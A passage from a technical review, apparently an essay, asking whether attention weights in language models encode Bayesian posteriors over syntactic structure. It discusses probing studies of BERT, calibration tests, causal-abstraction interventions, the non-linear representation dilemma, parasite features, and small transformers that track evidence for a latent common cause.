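| Adjective ("old man") | 75.6% | 68.3% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Subject ("Maria watched") | 58.5% | 45.5% | 60.7% | 40.4% |

An untrained BERT scored below 17% on all four relations, so these patterns come from training. But neither group found an attention head that parses whole sentences well. The best attention head in the study by Clark and colleagues identified the correct syntactic head for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues built a complete tree for each sentence by finding the one with the highest total attention weight. These trees were not much better than a chain linking each word to the next, even though the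 method was given the correct root of each sentence.

*Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) extended this to 18 languages with a multilingual BERT. The best attention head for each language recovered 41% to 64% of the links, compared with 36% to 55% for joining neighbouring words. The improvement ranged from 1 percentage point in French, Italian and Chinese to 13 in Czech and German.

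Their method is badly suited to testing for a posterior, because it scores a pair of words by multiplying the attention weights in the two directions. Suppose an attention head put all of each word's weight on that word's correct dependency head. The weight from "man" to "watched" would be one, but the weight from "watched" to "man" would be zero, so their product would be zero. A perfect posterior would therefore score zero on this pair and every other.

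Ravishankar and colleagues also trained the model further as a parser. Its best score for English rose from 47% to 71%, though they measured this on the same sentences they had trained it on. Attention can therefore represent dependencies much more fully than it does after ordinary training. Updating only the value matrices raised the English score to 64%, nearly as high as the 65% from updating only the query and key matrices. A layer's value matrices don't affect its own attention weights, but they change the vectors from which later layers compute theirs.

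Information about syntax could also be spread over many attention heads. Clark and colleagues trained a probe that combines all 144:

$$p(i \text{ is the head of } j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ in attention head $k$, and $w_k$ and $u_k$ are learned. The probe found 61% of dependency heads, or 77% when its coefficients could depend on the words involved. A small network given only word vectors and distances, without BERT, found 58%. The probe uses the attention weights as evidence, which it adds up before applying a new softmax, so its success doesn't suggest that the weights are already probabilities.

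### Trees in the word vectors

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for syntax in the networks' vectors instead of their attention weights. The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. Their *structural probe* learns a matrix $B$ that makes squared distances between transformed vectors match distances in the tree:

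$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

The same matrix has to work for every sentence. Connecting the words that are closest under this measure then gives a tree.

The probe recovered 82.5% of links from the best layer of the larger BERT. Joining neighbouring words recovered 48.9%, and the best baseline, an untrained recurrent network on top of word vectors, recovered 59.8%. The transformed vectors needed only 64 to 128 dimensions, versus 1,024 in the original. However, the probe also recovered 77.0% from ELMo, a trained recurrent network without self-attention. Tree distances, like the belief states in hidden Markov models, can therefore appear without attention layers.

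The structural probe is trained on one correct tree per sentence, so its success shows that the vectors encode a tree but not that they encode probabilities. It could be adapted to test for probabilities. In "Maria watched the man with binoculars", the distance from "with" to "watched" is 1 if "watched" is its head and 2 if "man" is. If these two readings have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected distance from "with" is 1.4 to "watched" and 1.6 to "man". Researchers could train the probe on unambiguous sentences and check whether the distances it predicts for ambiguous ones fall between those of the two trees.

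Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) explains that a probe can only show whether a network encodes something in a form the probe can extract. The network might not use the encoded information. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that the results of syntactic probes do not explain how well language models do on targeted tests of grammar.

### What a posterior would predict

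If an attention head's weights are a posterior over dependency heads, they should do more than agree with a parser:

- **Calibration.** Among all the cases where a word gets a weight of 0.7, it should be the correct head about 70% of the time.
- **Ambiguity.** When a sentence has two plausible readings, both possible heads should keep a substantial weight.
- **Updating.** When a later word rules out one reading, the weight should move to the other.

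The accuracy figures for BERT do not measure calibration, because they depend only on which word gets the most weight. For example, squaring the weights 0.6 and 0.4 and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.69 and 0.31, which leaves the accuracy unchanged, but the two sets of weights can't both be calibrated. There seems to be no published test of whether attention weights are calibrated as probabilities of dependency heads. Clark and colleagues trained a probe that produces probabilities, but they report only its accuracy.

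Calibration is informative only when the attention weights also distinguish between sentences. In the data that Clark and colleagues used, a determiner's syntactic head is the next word 51.7% of the time. An attention head that always gave the next word a weight of 0.517, and divided the rest according to how often the syntactic head occurs at each other distance, would be perfectly calibrated for determiners without using any information about the sentence.

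The second and third predictions have closer tests, but these concern other parts of the network. They use *garden-path sentences*, which lead readers towards one interpretation until a later word rules it out. For example, someone reading "The guitarist knew the song was too long" may first take "the song" as the object of "knew", but "was" shows that it is the subject of a new clause.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied such sentences in Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features that people can often interpret. Most of the active features supported one reading, but some supported the other, and adjusting the strength of selected features changed which reading the model preferred. This is evidence that the models keep both readings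 available and use them in prediction, but it doesn't show that the features' strengths are probabilities. The sets of features also reproduced the whole model's preferences poorly. In Pythia, they produced 20% of the original preference in one type of sentence and 348% in another.

Hanna and Mueller then asked the models questions about the sentences and found that the models neither reused the earlier structural features nor built new ones to repair the first reading. However, *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) cites Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) for the finding that language models' internal representations reflect a change of reading at least some of the time.

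Zhou, Stanojević and Hale built a parser mainly to study human readers, but a direct test of attention would need one too. Their parser is a conditional random field over complete dependency trees. It hides the words a reader has not yet seen and computes a new distribution over trees after each word. In "The old man the boat", the distribution should at first favour "man" as a noun and then, after the second "the", shift towards "man" as a verb. The size of such shifts predicted human reading times on garden-path sentences better than the improbability of the next word did.

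Researchers could use a probabilistic parser trained on annotated trees to calculate the probability of each possible head for a word, then compare these probabilities with attention weights before and after the word that resolves the ambiguity. The parser's probabilities are only one model's posterior, so researchers would also need to test whether they are calibrated.

### Obstacles to testing attention weights

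Softmax makes every attention head's weights sum to one, even when the relation the head usually follows is absent. Models that generate text from left to right often put much of this weight on the first token, whatever it is. BERT uses the marker that separates passages of text in a similar way. Clark and colleagues found that this marker received over half the attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with about 1/64 under an even spread. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in this attention had little effect on the output. In the head that links objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the marker, which suggests that attending to it lets a head have little effect when its usual relation is absent.

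A researcher could interpret the marker's weight as the probability that the relation is absent, or could discard it and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. If the marker gets 0.60, "watched" 0.28 and "man" 0.12, the probability for "watched" is 0.28 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. These can't both be calibrated, so the researcher has to choose a method before testing calibration.

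Left-to-right models have a further problem because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "Maria watched the man", neither "Maria" nor "the" can attend to its dependency head, which comes later. A verb can attend back to its subject, but the attention weights would then be probabilities of which word is the subject, not of which word is the head.

Even when the possible heads come before a word, the attention weights at that word can't reflect later evidence. In the reader's model from the original example, "watched" and "man" are equally likely to be the head of "with" until "binoculars" appears, when their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. The weights at "with" are fixed before then, so they can at best match the earlier 0.5 and 0.5. The updated probabilities could appear only at "binoculars" or later, where the weights are computed from a different query. Testing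 whether these models update therefore requires a theory of where the revised probabilities should appear.

It is also unclear which attention weights to test. One attention head in BERT was the best at finding the syntactic heads of adjectives, nouns in compounds and two kinds of auxiliary verb, while other attention heads were best for other relations. A researcher who picks the best attention head for each relation has already used the correct parses. Combining attention heads with a trained probe does not solve this, because cross-entropy training pushes a probe's output towards calibration whatever its inputs are. The output might then pass the test because of the probe's training rather than the attention weights.

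### Changing the weights

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. As Ravishankar and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace found that the weights correlated weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can't be separated from the rest of the network in this way. They also tested the alternative weights, which performed poorly. In their view, attention can provide a plausible explanation without being the only one. Clark and colleagues defend studying attention as a way to learn what information a model has acquired, even if the model doesn't always use it.

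If attention weights represent a posterior that the network uses to make predictions, changing the weights should change the output in the way the new posterior implies. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) made all the attention uniform in one layer of BERT at a time and tested the model's grammar. When a prepositional phrase separated a verb from its subject, accuracy was 85% in the unaltered model and between 80% and 93% in the altered ones, depending on the layer. The largest loss on any of the 13 tests was 14 percentage points. BERT could mostly do without whatever the weights in a single early layer represented, perhaps because other layers supplied the same information.

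Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, ran a more specific test on the smallest version of GPT-2. Earlier work had identified four of its attention heads that usually attend from verbs to their subjects. Timkey and Linzen gave the model sentences such as "The flower by the bed is" and made these four attend from the verb only to "bed". They then compared the probabilities of "blooming", which suits the flower, and "made", which suits the bed. If $P$ is the probability of "blooming" when these two words are the only options, the model's preference for the true subject is

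$$\sigma = \frac{P_{\text{flower by the bed}} - P_{\text{bed}}}{P_{\text{flower}} - P_{\text{bed}}}$$

where $P_{\text{flower}}$ and $P_{\text{bed}}$ come from the unaltered model's predictions after "The flower is" and "The bed is". A value of 1 means that the model treats the flower as the subject, and 0 means that it treats the bed as the subject.

If the attention weights in these heads were the model's only belief about the subject, moving all the attention to "bed" should have brought $\sigma$ close to 0. Its average over 46 sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject. Timkey and Linzen compared the effect of switching attention between the two nouns in these heads with the effect of doing so in four random heads. The difference was not significant for the chosen pairs of words, but it was significant for the distribution over the whole vocabulary.

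This is evidence against the idea that these four heads' weights control the model's choice of subject, but it does not rule out a belief stored elsewhere. The four heads are in the first half of the network, so later layers could retrieve the subject again, and the vector at "bed" may already contain information about the flower. Timkey and Linzen suggest redundancy as one explanation. Another is that the heads are left over from an earlier stage of training, when they mattered more. Timkey and Linzen tested one small model from 2019 on one type of sentence, so the result may not hold for current models.

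Studies of newer models also suggest redundancy. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) edited attention in EuroLLM 1.7B for translation choices that depend on context, such as a pronoun's gender. Many attention heads gave high weight to the relevant word, but raising that weight to 0.99 did not improve accuracy. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 0.99 in two of these heads and concluded that neither was crucial.

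*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) removed individual components while language models carried out syntactic transformations. Several attention heads contributed to each transformation, and none was a bottleneck. Feed-forward layers accounted for 65% of the measured effect and attention for 35%, which suggests that much of the syntactic computation takes place outside the attention weights. Attention isn't necessarily less important, though, because feed-forward layers depend on it for information from other words.

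### Latent structure that linguists would not recognise

A defender of the posterior interpretation can reply that a network's latent structure need not match linguists' trees. This is reasonable, because linguists use different conventions. In the annotation scheme that Clark and colleagues used, the head of "with" is "watched" or "man", depending on the reading. In Universal Dependencies, which Htut and colleagues used, the head of "with" is "binoculars", and the head of "binoculars" is ambiguous. In a phrase like "Maria's binoculars", one of BERT's attention heads links "binoculars" to "'s", whereas the annotators linked it to "Maria". Even the latent heads that Wu and Tu built into their model only partly matched human-designed dependencies.

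The reply protects the claim from low parsing scores but weakens it considerably. Testing whether a weight of 0.7 is calibrated requires a correct answer to compare it with. If the latent variable is simply whatever the attention head attends to, there is no such answer, and the claim reduces to the one that Singh and Buckley showed to be true of any attention layer, including an untrained one.

The defender could instead describe the latent variable in advance, without relying on a treebank or any view about dependency trees. For instance, a weight might be the probability that the next word will describe the flower rather than the bed. The model's prediction should then be a mixture of its predictions after "The flower is" and "The bed is", in proportions given by the weights. This proposal can be tested, and it failed for the four attention heads in GPT-2.

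Without any such description, only weak constraints remain. The martingale test of Falck and colleagues doesn't require a named latent variable, but it applies to a model's predictions, not to its attention weights. Bayes' rule also limits how fast a belief can change: a hypothesis's new probability cannot exceed its old probability divided by the probability the observer had assigned to the new word. If a network assigned the next word a probability of 0.9, that word can raise a belief from 0.5 to at most 0.56. In a model that recomputes its attention as words appear, a jump in an attention weight from 0.5 to 0.99 after that word would show that the weights were not a posterior consistent with the model's own predictions. But an attention head whose weights never changed would always pass this test.

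## Interventions and what it takes to implement an algorithm

Only interventions can show that a network implements an inference algorithm, and the theory of *causal abstraction* defines how the network should respond to them if it does. Applying the theory requires a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, and a flexible enough translation can make almost any network pass this test.

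### Swapping values between inputs

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes networks and algorithms in the same terms, as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for calculating it from others. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, for example by fixing the variable at 0, and the variables that depend on it change accordingly. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if it leaves out detail but still correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

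Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use an example from research on children and animals. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether they show the same relation. Two squares and two circles match because the objects in each pair are the same. A square with a circle and a star with a moon also match, because the objects in each pair differ. If $A_1$ to $A_4$ are the four objects, coded as 0 or 1, one algorithm for this is

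$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

where square brackets mean 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. In the causal graph, arrows run from $A_1$ and $A_2$ to $B_1$, from $A_3$ and $A_4$ to $B_2$, and from $B_1$ and $B_2$ to the answer $C$.

A small network, adapted from one of theirs, does the same task with four neurons in its first layer. These neurons compute $A_1 - A_2$, $A_2 - A_1$, $A_3 - A_4$ and $A_4 - A_3$, with negative results replaced by 0. If $a$ is the sum of the first two neurons and $b$ the sum of the last two, the output is $|a-b| - 0.99(a+b)$, with negative results also replaced by 0. The output is 0 for a match and positive otherwise. The alignment map pairs $B_1$ with the first two neurons, which are equal only when $A_1 = A_2$, and pairs $B_2$ with the last two.

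Neither (1, 1, 0, 1) nor (0, 1, 1, 1) is a match. If the algorithm processes the first input but takes $B_1$ from the second, both $B_1$ and $B_2$ are 0, so the answer changes to a match. In the network, the first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) for the first input and (0, 1, 0, 0) for the second. Replacing the first two values in the first input's layer with those from the second gives (0, 1, 0, 1), and the output falls from 0.01 to 0, as the algorithm predicts. The network cannot have got this result by copying the second input's answer, because that answer was also "no match".

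Researchers call this swap an *interchange intervention*. They repeat it for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. The general condition for a perfect match is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

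Trained networks seldom keep a variable in its own neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that earlier work on a network trained for this task could not match the algorithm to sets of neurons, but succeeded after rotating the space of activations. The method, *distributed alignment search*, swaps the values of a few rotated coordinates between inputs and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. Because this trains the map between algorithm and network to pass the test, success is convincing only if the map has limited freedom or works on inputs it wasn't trained on.

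### Swapping a belief

The same method can test for a posterior. In "Maria watched the man with binoculars", the reader gives "watched" a probability of 0.6 as the head of "with". Suppose that the next sentence begins "The binoculars were", and that the reader expects "hers" with probability 0.9 if Maria was using them and 0.1 if the man was carrying them. The probability of "hers" is then

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

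Suppose also that in "Maria watched the man with a telescope", the posterior for "watched" is 0.9. If researchers replace the first sentence's posterior with this one and change nothing else, the probability of "hers" should rise from 0.58 to 0.82. A rise to only 0.65 would be in the right direction but smaller than Bayes' rule requires. Copying the entire activation would be a worse test because it would also transfer information about the telescope.

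This swap tests how a belief affects a prediction. Bayes' rule also determines how the belief should change when more evidence arrives. If the first sentence continues "around his neck", and these words are eight times as probable when the man has the binoculars, the odds on "watched" should fall from 3:2 to 3:16 without the swap (a posterior of 0.16) and from 9:1 to 9:8 with it (0.53). A coordinate that affected only the immediate prediction could pass the first test but not this one. Emneby and colleagues intervened at the last step of the Mess3 network, so they could run only the first kind of test.

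To run the second test on a left-to-right model, researchers would have to replace the belief everywhere the network stores it, or block the paths that would let later positions recompute it from the original words.

### Implementation and representation

According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, a system implements an algorithm if one can describe the system in new variables and then simplify this description into the algorithm, while still predicting the effects of interventions correctly. The new variables must contain exactly the same information as the old ones. The definition depends on which translations from old to new variables one permits, which can range from a narrow class, such as rotations, to a very wide one, such as all one-to-one functions.

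They describe a second circuit for the matching task to show why the choice matters. One of its variables, $D_1$, checks whether the first two objects are equal. Another, $D_2$, calculates the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. No part of the circuit compares the last two objects separately. Yet $[D_1 = D_2]$ always has the value that $B_2$ would have, so a translation can recover the original algorithm. Setting $B_1$ to 0 in this circuit requires fixing $D_1$ at 0 and rewiring $D_2$ to check only whether the last two objects differ.

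Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as implementation because the translation gives complete control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms. They add that a true claim of implementation need not be a good explanation. The claim that the circuit compares each pair separately would mislead someone who wants to know how it reaches its answer.

They also adopt three conditions for a part of a system to *represent* something. The part must carry information about it, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent it. For a posterior, probes can test the first condition and interventions can test the second. The third requires a correct posterior that is independent of the network. When researchers know the data-generating model, they can say that a belief of 0.8 should have been 0.9. If they instead derive an implied model from the network's own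 weights, as in the derivations that hold for any weights, the network's belief is correct by definition and can't meet the third condition.

Even when the posterior is known, it may be unclear whether a network is making a mistake. For example, one could call the additive belief in the Mess3 networks an inaccurate posterior or an accurate sum of separate corrections. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that whenever a network fits an algorithm imperfectly, a different algorithm that includes the mistakes will fit the network better. To say that the network misrepresents something, one has to prefer the less accurate description, perhaps because it is simpler or predicts more.

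### The triviality problem

Philosophers knew long before deep learning that loose standards for implementation have absurd consequences. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, by such standards, any ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton (a simple computer that moves through a list of states). A rock passes through a series of physical states, so one can label the first with the automaton's first state, the second with its second, and so on. John Searle argued in 1992 that, by similar standards, the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules would match the program.

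A common reply is that these labels describe only what did happen, whereas an implementation must also behave correctly under other inputs and keep the algorithm's variables in separate parts. Causal abstraction builds in both requirements. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the requirements are not enough if the alignment map can be any one-to-one function. Under five assumptions, every network then implements every algorithm for its task:

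- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- In every layer, there are activations that would make the network produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
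- The network already gives the right answers.

The theorem covers interventions whose values come from real inputs, including values produced by earlier swaps. Researchers normally use this kind of intervention.

The second and third assumptions explain why it works. Since every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complex map can identify both inputs from the swapped activations. It can then set the activations to values that make the network produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore determines the answer, and the network only has to turn the chosen activations into an output.

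A network that gives correct answers could therefore pass as an implementation of inside-outside, belief propagation or a lookup table. The theorem concerns only the network's most probable output, so a test that compares whole probability distributions is stricter. That test would still be unreliable with an unrestricted map, which could be constructed to find an activation that gives the required distribution.

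Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They trained a small three-layer network on the matching task, with vectors as the objects. When the maps were rotations, the match to an algorithm that computes both equalities became much worse in the third layer, which would suggest that the network had already used these variables. When the maps were flexible and non-linear, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

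The next experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. The language models were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. They could also align it, less accurately, with the two smallest models after training, even though these models never learned the task.

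The largest model could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Rotations came close only at the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did without interventions, so even a rotation may help solve the task.

### Restricting the map and testing new inputs

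Limiting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that this is justified only if networks store the relevant variables linearly. That may be false for posteriors, since *The Shape of Beliefs* found some on curved surfaces. A researcher who permits only linear maps might therefore miss a real belief, but permitting any map means always finding one, even if the network doesn't have it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks and recommend deciding case by case.

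Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the language task, the learned map failed on the new names. It had evidently memorised facts about particular names and had not learned a general variable for their order.

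Geiger, Harding and Icard also think a good explanation must generalise. If a child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace faces. They cite an experiment on whether a price lies between two numbers, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle variations such as a different currency. For a posterior over dependency heads, researchers could train the map on "with" and test it on "from" or "near", or train it on nearly certain sentences and test it on ambiguous ones.

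### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network and make the combination look like a variable that the network uses. One direction separates the inputs into groups, and the other changes the output. A *parasite feature* uses the difference between the groups to push the network along the second direction.

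They illustrate this with a false rule of English, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. The rule would produce "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are". A competent model does not follow this rule. Suppose someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The neuron cannot affect the model's output, yet a linear map can make it appear to control the verb.

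The reason is visible in the formula for swapping a single coordinate after a linear map:

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w$$

The vector $h_b$ is the activation for the sentence that receives the new value, and $h_s$ is the activation for the sentence that supplies it. The map reads the difference between them along $r$ and writes the change along $w$, which can differ from $r$.

Let the first number in each activation stand for gender and the second for the number of the verb, with negative values for singular. The man's sentence is (−1, −1) and the woman's is (1, −1). If the map reads only gender, $r = (1, 0)$, and writes to both, $w = (1, 1)$, then swapping the woman's value into the man's sentence gives

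$$(-1, -1) + 2 \times (1, 1) = (1, 1)$$

The second number is now positive, so the model writes a plural verb. Swapping between two sentences about men changes nothing. The swaps therefore have the effects the false rule predicts, although gender did not influence the verb before the researcher connected the two.

A rotation must read and write along the same direction. If that direction were halfway between the two axes, the rotation would move the man's sentence only to (0, 0), the border between singular and plural. If the neuron encoded gender as −3 and 3, the same rotation would produce a clear plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that both kinds of map can find parasites when the groups of inputs are compact enough and far enough apart, though the conditions are stricter for rotations.

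### Two parasites in language models

Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for parasites in real models with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The maps rotated the activations and could then stretch and combine two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1b, they trained a map on 400 pairs of sentences to make gender control the verb, and it had a strong effect on new pairs. They found the same effect in Qwen2-1.5b. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations alone did about as well as the more flexible maps.

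Researchers are unlikely to propose this rule, and comparing outputs would refute it immediately because the models ordinarily write a singular verb after both subjects. The second case is more worrying because the proposed algorithm was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and one hypothesis in a benchmark for interpretability methods is that it uses a variable that records whether to carry the one. For example, 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not. If the model uses this variable, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

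Rotations failed to find such a variable, but the more flexible maps found a coordinate that controlled the tens digit as the algorithm predicted. Sutter, Yao and colleagues checked this coordinate in three ways. They moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. In a comparison with real subject-verb agreement, the activations already lay in the region that produced their own output, and a single direction could both separate the cases and change the output.

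They also removed the two-dimensional space from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after they removed random two-dimensional spaces. The model therefore hardly needed the supposed carry variable to add. This check isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Finally, they trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount. Carrying has nothing to do with adding 3 or 7 to an answer, so finding a map that changes the answer by 10 is poor evidence that the model uses the carry. These results do not rule out that Llama stores a real carry variable in some non-linear form.

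The work extends an earlier dispute. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that an intervention can activate a direction that is dormant in normal use, and Wu and colleagues replied that this does not by itself make the result misleading. Parasites can occur even when both directions are active in normal use, as long as the network does not connect them.

A network might contain a decodable posterior that it does not use, like the low-variance directions that Emneby and colleagues found, along with a separate direction that makes "hers" more probable. A linear map could combine the two, and swaps would then change the prediction in a graded way, as if the network used the posterior. Stronger evidence would come from an intervention in which one belief changed several predictions at once, in proportions that followed from Bayes' rule and that the researchers had not used to find the belief.

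### A common cause and its two effects

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) reports an intervention of this kind. The data consist of groups of three tokens. One token gives the value of a cause, plus or minus with equal probability, and the other two give the values of its effects. Each effect independently matches the cause with probability $p$, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context. Each of the three contexts has its own six tokens. The tokens in a group come in random order, so one or both effects sometimes come before the cause, and the network has to infer the cause from them.

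If $p = 0.8$, one positive effect gives odds of 4:1 that the cause is positive. A second raises the odds to 16:1, because the effects are independent once the cause is known. On the log scale, each effect adds or subtracts the same amount, $\lambda = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.39 here.

The 45 transformers each had two layers, one attention head per layer and 4,051 parameters. Each network was never trained to predict the cause after both effects in one of the contexts. It could learn how much a single effect counts in that context, but to combine two effects there, it had to apply what it had learned from the other contexts. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 15 networks for each choice of held-out context. They checked every network at up to 2,000 points in training and kept the version whose predictions were closest to the exact Bayesian ones, so the 45 networks are a favourable sample.

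The selected networks predicted accurately overall. Their KL divergence from the correct answer was about ten times as large on the held-out cases but still far below that of a random baseline. Token order did not affect their predictions. Once the cause was given, the first effect correctly had almost no influence on their predictions of the second.

### How the networks combine the evidence

To find out which attention layer mattered, Mohammadpour and Franke replaced attention outputs with those from other sequences. In each network, only one of the two attention layers had much effect. It was the first layer in 31 networks and the second in 14. That layer's attention weights depend only on position, and after two tokens the residual stream is approximately the average of what each token would have contributed by itself.

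An average loses information that a sum keeps. If a positive effect counts as 1 and a negative one as −1, two positive effects have an average of 1, the same as a single positive effect. The table compares the average with the exact posterior for $p = 0.8$.

| Effects seen | Exact log-odds of a positive cause | Exact probability | Belief after attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two positive | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1 |
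| One positive | 1.39 | 0.80 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One negative | −1.39 | 0.20 | −1 |
| Two negative | −2.77 | 0.06 | −1 |

The belief after attention takes three values, while the posterior takes five. The final layer norm supplies most of the missing information because it divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, and that size depends on how many tokens the network has seen.

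Each token's vector records the token's value and which of the three variables it belongs to. The parts that identify the variables have equal lengths and add up to zero, so the average of any two is half as long as a single one. If the two effects agree, averaging preserves the length of the evidence while the rest of the vector shrinks, so dividing by the vector's overall size increases the evidence's relative size.

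Suppose that the identifying part has length 6 after one token and the evidence has length 1. The overall length is $\sqrt{36+1} = 6.08$. After two effects that agree, the identifying part has length 3 and the evidence still has length 1, so the overall length is $\sqrt{9+1} = 3.16$. Dividing by 3.16 instead of 6.08 makes the evidence 1.92 times as strong, close to the factor of 2 that Bayes' rule requires. The network has in effect multiplied the average by the number of observations, which gives the sum.

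In the held-out contexts, the log-odds were correct after one effect but too small after two. The squared size of the residual stream fell only 67% as much as in the other contexts. In the illustration, this would make the evidence only 1.4 times as strong. Mohammadpour and Franke traced the shortfall to many slight misalignments between the vectors that different parts of the network add to the residual stream, with no single part responsible.

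### Changing one belief and checking two predictions

For the main test, Mohammadpour and Franke added different amounts of belief to the residual stream right after the working attention layer. They then measured the network's predictions for both the cause and the effect it had not yet seen. If $\Lambda_X$ is the log-odds that the cause is positive and $\Lambda_Y$ the log-odds that the unseen effect is, Bayes' rule requires

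$$\tanh(\Lambda_Y/2) = (2p-1)\tanh(\Lambda_X/2)$$

The hyperbolic tangent converts log-odds into twice the probability minus one. If $p = 0.8$ and the probability of a positive cause is 0.8, the probability of a positive second effect should be $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If an intervention raises the probability of a positive cause to 0.94, it should raise the probability of a positive second effect to 0.76. There would be no reason to expect both probabilities to change by these amounts if the direction only made the positive cause token more probable.

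After one observed effect, adding one unit of belief changed the log-odds of the cause by slightly less than $\lambda$. After two, the change was larger by about the factor the researchers expected from the layer norm. The prediction for the unseen effect followed the Bayesian relation across the tested range, most closely when $p$ was 0.9. These results cover all 135 combinations of network and context.

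The paper's formula for the output assumes that the log-odds of both predictions grow in proportion to the added belief. If that holds, the agreement cannot hold for beliefs of every strength. For $p = 0.8$, the formula would give the unseen effect a probability of 0.91 after three units of added belief. Under Bayes' rule, the probability cannot exceed 0.8, because even when the cause is certain, it produces a matching effect only 80% of the time.

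This evidence satisfies the three conditions for representation. The belief coordinate carries information about the cause, and the network uses it for two different predictions. The coordinate can also be wrong, since the data-generating model determines the right answer and the networks were underconfident in the held-out cases. Those cases also show some of the generalisation that Geiger, Harding and Icard ask for, though the new contexts had the same structure as the old ones.

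There is less reason to suspect a parasite here than in the addition task, because Mohammadpour and Franke took the belief direction from differences between the networks' own activations, whereas Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained their maps to produce particular outputs. But Mohammadpour and Franke report no comparison with random directions and do not remove the belief coordinate to see whether the predictions get worse. Adding several units of belief can also push the activations outside the range that occurs in normal use. Swapping the belief between real sequences would avoid this problem. The experiments that located the attention layer did swap activations, but they swapped the layer's entire output rather than the belief alone.

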